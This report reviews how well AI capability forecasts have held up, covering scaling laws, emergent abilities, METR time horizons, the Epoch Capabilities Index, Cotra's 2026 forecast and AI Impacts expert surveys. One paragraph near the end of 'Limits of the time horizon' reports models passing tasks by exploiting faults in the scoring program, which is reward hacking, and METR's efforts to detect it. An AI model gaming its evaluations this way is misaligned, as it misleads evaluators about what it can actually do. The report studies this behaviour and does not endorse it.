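This is strong evidence that a developer can predict some scores, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The method requires smaller models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because one can't take the logarithm of a pass rate of zero. OpenAI also knew the compute and training method, which it kept secret, so an outsider couldn't have made the same forecast. Its advance predictions covered loss and success at writing short programs, but not the results that attracted the most attention. One of these was a simulated bar exam, on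 which GPT-3.5 had scored near the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 scored near the top tenth.

The earlier trend predicted the wrong direction of change on one task, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. It came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do *worse*. Several earlier models had followed that pattern, but GPT-4 reversed it, so extending the downward trend would have given a worse forecast than assuming no change.

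### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and conclude that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

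| Task | Model | Training compute at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions without repeating common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context is the most instructive case because there is a record of what experts thought. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, did much better than chance. A trend line through the earlier models' scores would have been flat, so it would not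 have predicted this improvement either.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in ability come mostly from how the answers are scored. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers scored addition digit by digit, instead of marking the whole sum right or wrong, they found that models improved gradually as they grew.

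For example, suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model's chance of getting each step right rises by ten percentage points whenever compute grows tenfold. If mistakes are independent and the chance per step is p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Compute, relative to the first model | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
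| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would score zero about nine times out of ten, and the second more than half the time. A forecaster who saw only the first three models' whole-task scores, and kept adding the last gain of about 2 points, would wrongly predict 5% for the fourth model and 7% for the fifth. A forecaster who had recorded the results of individual steps would predict both scores correctly.

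Even with the steps recorded, a small error in the estimated step accuracy causes a larger error in the forecast. If the last model gets 92% of steps right instead of 90%, it completes 43% of the tasks instead of 35%. The forecaster also has to know which smaller steps to measure. For someone who needs a correct sum, the sudden rise in correct sums is still real even if accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly.

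Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They measured the loss on six of their tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also pointed out that scores jump on some simple classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that could be partly wrong.

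Later experiments support the view that scoring is only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability models gave the right answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still stayed flat until the training loss fell below a threshold, then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained on addition fell into two clusters depending on the random numbers used in training, and that the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, even a perfect scaling law could only give the probability that the next training run will produce an ability.

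According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives each wrong answer. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 30% and each of three wrong answers less than that, so it scores a point. A larger model might give the right answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, and lose the point. Forecasters therefore have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale, as well as that of the right answer.

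Partial credit can reveal progress that a score near zero hides, but it doesn't follow that every later jump was predictable.

### How well scale predicts other task scores

GPT-4 is a single case, so studies covering many models or tasks are a better guide to how often such forecasts work. These studies reach different results, largely because their forecasters had different information.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer has trained in the same way at different sizes. They found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores on common benchmarks, and that one general factor explained nearly 80%. Simplified to one factor, their method uses two equations:

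ln(y/(1 − y)) = βS + a

S = θ ln C + ν

Here y is the score on the task of interest, as a fraction of the maximum, S is the model's general ability, and C is its training compute. The constants β and a depend on the task, while θ and ν depend on the model family. The first equation gives an S-curve, which can look like a sudden jump when researchers have tested only a few models.

They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to even weaker models only, because many of the 47 had already nearly mastered those tasks. The predictions were accurate, often even when the curves were fitted to models that had scored only slightly above chance. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including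 one with 405 billion parameters. The curves again extrapolated well.

Forecasts from training compute alone had much larger errors. Ruan and colleagues discuss earlier work by Owen, who also fitted S-curves to compute using public models from different families. Combining families is a problem because they differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so two models with the same compute can have quite different scores.

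Using general ability avoids this problem, but it predicts one of a model's scores from its other scores, which nobody has until the model exists. Predicting a future model's score from its computing budget also requires the second equation, whose constants are unknown for a family that nobody has trained yet. In 2024, the method would have helped predict how a newly released model would do on an untested task, but it couldn't have given the year in which a model would reach a certain score.

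Other researchers have tried to predict task scores directly from loss, with less success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. A simple curve closely fit the relationship between score and loss on text held back from training for only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or had no trend.

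The text used to measure the loss could change which training data seemed to produce faster improvement. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's scores followed a smooth curve while the other's went up and down, possibly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices.

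The 39% is a share of the tasks in one study, not the chance that a forecast about a leading model will succeed. Some of the irregular tasks may look smoother over a wider range of models. In one of the two groups' experiments, a reading test appeared to have no trend only because the models were too similar in loss. An average over many tasks can also be steadier than results on single tasks, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. But their result is evidence against assuming that a task will follow a smooth curve just because the loss does.

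### Scale and changes of method

Scaling laws explain much of the surprise about language models. In early 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al.) gave readers good reason to expect that much larger models would predict text better, and by how much. Readers could not have worked out that the larger models would also be able to do three-digit arithmetic, which nobody had trained them to do. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 suggest that by 2022, someone with access to the company's smaller models could have predicted how much better larger models would get at writing short programs.

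Other advances came from using compute differently. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher, with about the same compute. On the corrected fit, their losses differed by only 0.03. Much of Codex's score likewise came from its training on code. In both cases, a forecaster could have extrapolated compute correctly and still predicted too low a score.

New methods can also change the scale at which abilities appear. One team found that training models to follow written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and only helped models with around 100 billion. Wei and colleagues note that another team soon got the same improvement from smaller models of a different design. A forecaster who had treated the first threshold as fixed would have greatly overestimated the compute the ability needed.

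Since 2024, scaling laws have left out more of what developers do to train and run models. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams, further training on human feedback made almost no difference to its average score, so a forecast based on the original training could account for most of the result. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train models to reason at length before they reply. The formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann have no term for this training or for the compute a model uses to reply. The tests by Ruan and Lourie and their colleagues don't cover models trained this way either, so the error rates from those tests may not apply to them.

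Forecasters can sometimes predict the effect of a new method once they know about it. Ruan and colleagues did this for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues had listed the technique as emergent because, in one family of models, it helped only those trained with more than about 10²³ operations. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to weaker models' scores with the technique and another to their scores without it, and correctly predicted how much it would improve stronger models' scores on school mathematics problems. They could do this only because somebody had already invented the technique and tried it on the weaker models.

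## Trends over calendar time: capability indices and task length

A forecaster who doesn't know how companies will train their next models can leave compute out and plot ability against release date. The trend combines the effects of larger budgets, better chips and new training methods, and the forecaster assumes only that together they will keep producing progress at the same rate. The curve can't show why progress sped up or whether the faster pace will last, because the passage of time doesn't cause progress. In the hindcasts of technology costs, forecasts based on time were almost as accurate as those based on cumulative production, but only because production tended to grow steadily.

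Tracking a trend over many years also requires a measure that saturates more slowly than a single benchmark. The two most widely used are METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as a task length, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks for AI systems, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, which takes a person about eight hours.

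METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives each system its own h and β, where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon.

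Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The system then has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 65% on a half-hour task. It has an 80% chance on a task of about 12 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about five times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found similar ratios, between four and six. The horizon measures how difficult a task the system can do, not how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

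Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. That is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one about every 193 days. The line fitted to all the leading models gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, did not include o3 and gave 212 days, or about seven months.

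The choice of an exponential was less arbitrary here than for the invented benchmark with scores of 4%, 8% and 15%. METR reports on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-curve because growth hasn't slowed.

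### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A simple version for AI models and benchmarks is:

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. An old model scores 50% on the easier one, a newer model scores 88% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one, and the newest scores 88% on the harder one. Each model is then about 2 points more able than the one before, so the newest is 4 points ahead of the oldest, even though they share no benchmark. The series can therefore continue after a benchmark saturates,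 as long as someone has made a harder one by then.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that combining benchmarks in this way produces an index whose points have no meaning outside it, whereas a time horizon has a unit that people understand. The forecaster therefore has to find out separately what a model with a score of 160 can do.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year. The technology writer Naam wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that ratio, the index implies that the horizon doubled about every seven and a half months before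 April 2024 and every four months afterward. METR's data show almost the same change, but this is only weak confirmation because both measures cover many of the same models and the ratio comes from METR's sample.

The newer slope, which Epoch AI fitted to data up to December 2025, has held up so far. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a rate of 15 points a year predicts about 166 for September 2026, while the older rate predicts about 159. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and it scored 167.

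Whether progress sped up again in late 2025 depends on which models one includes. METR examined Anthropic's records in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Data on Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but outside forecasters don't normally have those data. The cause is also uncertain. METR thinks AI-assisted research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, while Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

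### METR's 2025 trend as a forecast

Kwa and colleagues treated their line as a naive forecast. If it continued, AI systems would reach a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. They noticed that progress seemed to have been faster since 2024. A line fitted only to models released since then had a doubling time of 118 days in the original paper, and it moved much of the probability of reaching the one-month horizon to 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in this line because it relied on only seven leading models.

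Both lines can now be scored. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and had a horizon of about one hour. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and remeasured some models, so two models have two results. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | Forecast, doubling every 212 days | Forecast, doubling every 118 days | Measured, original tasks | Measured, enlarged set |
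|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.6 hours | – | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 4 hours | About 11 hours | – | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

The faster line was very accurate on the original tasks through the end of 2025. On the enlarged set it was somewhat low for every model but stayed inside the confidence interval. The seven-month line, the paper's headline result, fell below the interval for all four models, and by February 2026 it was too low by a factor of almost four. These four misses aren't independent, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon at once.

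A forecaster who extrapolated the exponential trend would still have done far better than one who expected little change. The extrapolation used the wrong slope, but the paper had already reported a better one, with a warning that it was based on few models.

The newest measurements suggest that even the faster line was too slow. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For Astra, the seven-month line gives a forecast of 6 hours and the four-month line gives 26. If a work week is 40 hours, the first forecast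 was low by a factor of six and the second by about a third. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed. If the 3.6-month pace continued, the leading models would reach the one-month horizon around April 2027, about two years ahead of the central forecast.

Extrapolation did much worse on a related measure, the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 and gave a median forecast of a little over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same researchers tested GPT-6 Astra a few months later. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the length at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra had almost saturated the tasks and the full range was 8 minutes to an hour.

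### The choice of fitting window

The enlarged set has 228 tasks, and using it changed the trend as well as the individual horizons. METR (2026) gives the doubling times for three periods on both sets.

| Models used | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR couldn't retest the oldest models and reused their old results. The rows differ a lot. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 17.

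Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth. When METR retested the models on the new tasks, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It had no rigid rule for selecting them, so the slope depends partly on which tasks happened to pass its quality checks.

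A single release can also sharply change a trend fitted to a very short window. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes on 19 November. A line between those two gives a doubling time of about eight months, and a forecaster who drew it might have concluded that the fast period was over. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes. A line from o3 to that model gives a doubling time of four and a half months.

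Farmer and Lafond found that more history always improved forecasts of technology costs, as one would expect if the underlying rate stays the same and the rest is noise. For time horizons, recent data gave better forecasts, probably because the rate changed when companies began training models to reason at length. A forecaster in early 2025 had to decide whether seven models were enough to show such a change. No statistical test could have settled that with much confidence, so the choice of window was a judgement, and it affected the forecast more than anything else in the calculation.

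### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, publicly predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. On 5 March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative.

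The best model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra remembered that horizons doubled about twice a year, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 hours, and she raised that to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. In the footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she calculated what three trends would have predicted. She also noticed that she should have counted from 24 November, when Anthropic released the model, not the start of January. The last column below uses the corrected start date, and the bottom row adds the trend METR published two weeks after her forecast.

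| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from January | End of 2026, counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |
| Since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | 86 hours | 114 hours |

These trend extrapolations all start from the same five hours, and the highest is seven times the lowest. Cotra's rule of thumb was a little faster than the strict long-run trend but much slower than any of the recent ones. Her median of 24 hours corresponds to a doubling about every 5.3 months, and her 80th percentile of 40 hours to one every four months. In effect, she gave less than a 20% chance that the pace since 2024 would continue. She later wrote that because she had taken the faster pace seriously, her median and especially her 80th percentile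 should have been higher.

On 20 February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, and in March it lowered the figure to about 12 after correcting a modelling mistake. The corrected figure was half of Cotra's median forecast for December, reached within six weeks. She didn't take the 12 hours literally because the confidence interval was wide, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

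The "work week" reported in November is close to her original 80th percentile. That isn't yet a surprise by this report's standard, and her January range looks less bad than she feared in March. But Astra came out in early September, and four more months at the reported pace would bring the best horizon to about 85 hours by the end of December, far outside that range and closer to her second guess.

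Cotra concluded that she would have done better to use the previous year's data than the previous seven years'. That was good advice for 2026, but the o3 example shows that it could easily have misled a forecaster a few weeks earlier. Her case is better evidence against relying on a remembered growth rate, since METR had published a faster recent trend ten months before her forecast.

She also gave a reason the horizon might start growing faster than exponentially. A person can't usefully split a one-hour debugging task among several colleagues, but a project that would take one person six months mostly consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents can reliably do two-week tasks, they might be able to divide a much larger project among themselves and finish it. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because dividing a large project so cleanly is itself a long and difficult task.

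*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, makes the opposite forecast. It attributes the fast pace to reinforcement learning and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. The doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet. Both arguments depend on causes that a trend fitted to dates can't identify, so a forecaster has to judge their strength separately from the trend.

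### Limits of the time horizon

The series is weakest at its top end, where forecasters most need it. The enlarged set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all 228 tasks as having lengths based on a value supplied by an expert. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. When a model can do most of the hardest tasks, there are few failures to fit the logistic curve to, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein of METR warned readers to take this uncertainty seriously.

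METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Claude Mythos Preview reached the set's limit that spring. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set. The chart therefore could not show in the summer of 2026 whether the trend was still on course.

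Errors in the human times affect the trend line's slope less than its level. If every task's length were wrong by the same factor of ten, the line would move up or down without tilting, and the date for any given horizon would shift by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month pace. An error that grows with task length would also change the slope, and METR relies on estimates mostly for the longest tasks.

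Measured task lengths also depend on who does the work. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than from the maintainers' times. A "ten-hour" horizon may therefore correspond to an hour or two of work by someone who knows the project.

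Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 models, replacing the assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed this flat stretch between 2023 and 2024, so part of the acceleration since 2024 could be an artefact of the tasks. The flat stretch can't explain all of the acceleration, because the horizon doubled about every three months after models had passed it, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later.

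Finally, the result can depend on how METR scores cheating. Some models pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of this with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then decide how to score the suspicious ones. Suppose a model passes 10 of 20 long tasks, four of them by cheating. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure, and 38% if METR drops those four tasks. With so few long tasks, such a difference could move the horizon by hours. The line between cheating and competence isn't always clear, and Metavert mentions cases in which agents lost credit for aiming at the score threshold in their instructions.

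### Benchmark tasks and research work

METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, which suits the way companies now train models. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with no clear feedback, than on tidy ones of the same length, though performance on both improved at a similar rate. The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

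Data from inside AI companies show much shorter time horizons on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two rates puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is still a small fraction of a work week, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, not far from METR's.

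Naam reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of data because he looks at 80% success. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The Epoch index implies a horizon 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The rough curve through OpenAI's published figures is consistent with this, since its 80% point rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, though this extrapolates the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to.

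The 50% and 80% horizons had grown at practically the same rate on METR's tasks, but on OpenAI's research tasks the choice between them seems to determine whether progress looks fast or slow. A forecaster who wants to know when agents will do such work unsupervised probably needs the 80% figure or a higher one, and there is less than a year of data for that.

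## Surveys of AI researchers scored against events

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers since 2016. These surveys are the longest record of how fast researchers expected AI to improve.

Grace and colleagues sent the first survey to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay, and when it would be able to do various jobs. It also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey took about 12 minutes. Each person saw only some of the questions, so a milestone's date could come from as few as 24 people.

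Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions, so the answers can be compared with events and with each other.

### How the question changes the answer

The forecast date for a milestone depended on whether the survey asked for the year by which it had a 50% chance of happening or for its probability by a fixed year. Scott Alexander's essay in Asterisk gives an example about classifying images. People asked for the year said 2020, which was four years away, while people asked for the probability by 2026 said 50%, which put even odds ten years away.

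To combine the responses, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 25 and 30% within 50. A straight line, an exponential waiting-time curve and a lognormal curve can all pass within two percentage points of these answers. But they reach 50% at different times, after 83, 97 and 106 years respectively, because the survey didn't ask about anything beyond 50 years.

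The largest wording effect came from asking some respondents about full automation instead of HLMI, meaning when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation can't logically come later than HLMI. Yet the 2016 respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2061 and of full automation at 2138. Those asked about full automation had just answered questions about particular jobs, which may have made them think of obstacles. Alexander suspects that many researchers had never considered the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot.

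The headline date for HLMI depends heavily on the questionnaire and on who answers it. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

In 2023 Alexander compared the median dates for the 32 milestones with what had happened, and concluded that the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median date and six came later. The researchers had also given dates by which they thought each milestone had a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, and he found only one result outside that range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, which the researchers had been 90% sure would happen by then.

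The table shows some of the milestones, with the dates from the 2022 survey for comparison.

| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Alexander's grade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for algorithms like quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2022 |
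| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | Met in 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not met |
| Beat the best *StarCraft* players | 2020 | 2025 | Not met |
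| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not met |

Alexander admitted that the grading was "hard and subjective", and there are problems with his count. At least seven milestones were late by the dates he lists. AI met two of them a year after the median date and still hadn't met five. He counts six milestones as early, but elsewhere in the essay he grades two of them, transcribing speech and building a 3D model of a scene from video, as unmet.

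Grading the forecasts in 2023 also biased the results towards early arrivals. Of the fifteen milestones with a median forecast date of 2026, six had already happened and counted as early, but the other nine couldn't yet count as late.

The more serious problem is that the errors followed a pattern. In Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper agree that the 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated, but point out that language, including programming, progressed faster than expected, while games and robotics progressed more slowly. Two exceptions are telephone banking, which is mostly language but came late, and poker, which is a game but came on time.

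Averaging the survey's errors makes it look more accurate than it was, because early and late misses cancel out. Sixteen milestones had either happened by 2023 or passed their median date. If one counts the five unmet ones as met in 2023, the average milestone came about 0.8 years before its median date, but the average miss in either direction was 2.4 years. The six early milestones came more than four years early on average. Relying on the survey would have meant preparing too late for chatbots and too early for laundry robots.

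"Just right" is therefore a fair description of the researchers' overall optimism about AI, which was not systematically too high or too low. They were much worse at predicting which abilities would come first.

### How wording affects the grade for quicksort

One of the clearest forecasting errors was on the milestone of writing Python code for algorithms like quicksort, a standard sorting method. Alexander graded it as met in 2021, about five years earlier than forecast.

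The grade depends on what counts as writing such code. If one working program is enough, the date could be 2020, because GPT-3 could already write simple Python programs. If the system must be reliable, 2021 looks too early, since that year's Codex failed most of HumanEval's short problems at the first attempt. The grade also depends on whether reproducing a familiar algorithm counts. Quicksort appears in many textbooks and public programs, so a language model can reproduce it even if it couldn't devise a sorting method. Someone answering in 2016, before such models existed, may well have imagined the harder task of devising one.

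In 2022, a year after AI had met this milestone by Alexander's grading, respondents gave it a median date of 2025. Either they hadn't noticed, or they read the question more strictly than he did. If they read it more strictly, some of the 2016 respondents probably did too, and the five-year error is exaggerated. But even on a strict reading, the 2016 forecast was probably a few years late, since Cotra and Piper note that language models could write much more complex programs than quicksort by 2022.

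The wording of a question can also change whether a milestone counts as earlier or later than forecast. The Metaculus tally counted *StarCraft* as early because an AI had beaten a professional player. Grace's survey asked about beating the *best* players, and Alexander graded that milestone as late.

### The 2022 survey and ChatGPT

The second survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ran from June to August that year. It again went to authors from the two conferences, and 17% responded. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so the two groups of respondents were mostly different people from the same field.

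ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges decided that it immediately met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four, five, five, nine and ten years. Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 median dates and none that came later. Eight of the nine came before the year by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening, so they are surprises by this report's definition.

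The count of nine milestones early and none late makes the survey look less accurate than it was. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began, including the poker milestone, which Grace had kept so that the questions would match those of 2016. Some respondents may have thought they had misunderstood a question about something AI could already do. No milestone could have been late by 2023, because the earliest median date was 2024.

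That leaves 29 milestones still open when the researchers answered. In a well-calibrated survey, about three of these in total should happen before their 10% date, but at least five did within about a year. This is still a bad result, but one product caused nearly all of it, so it's closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

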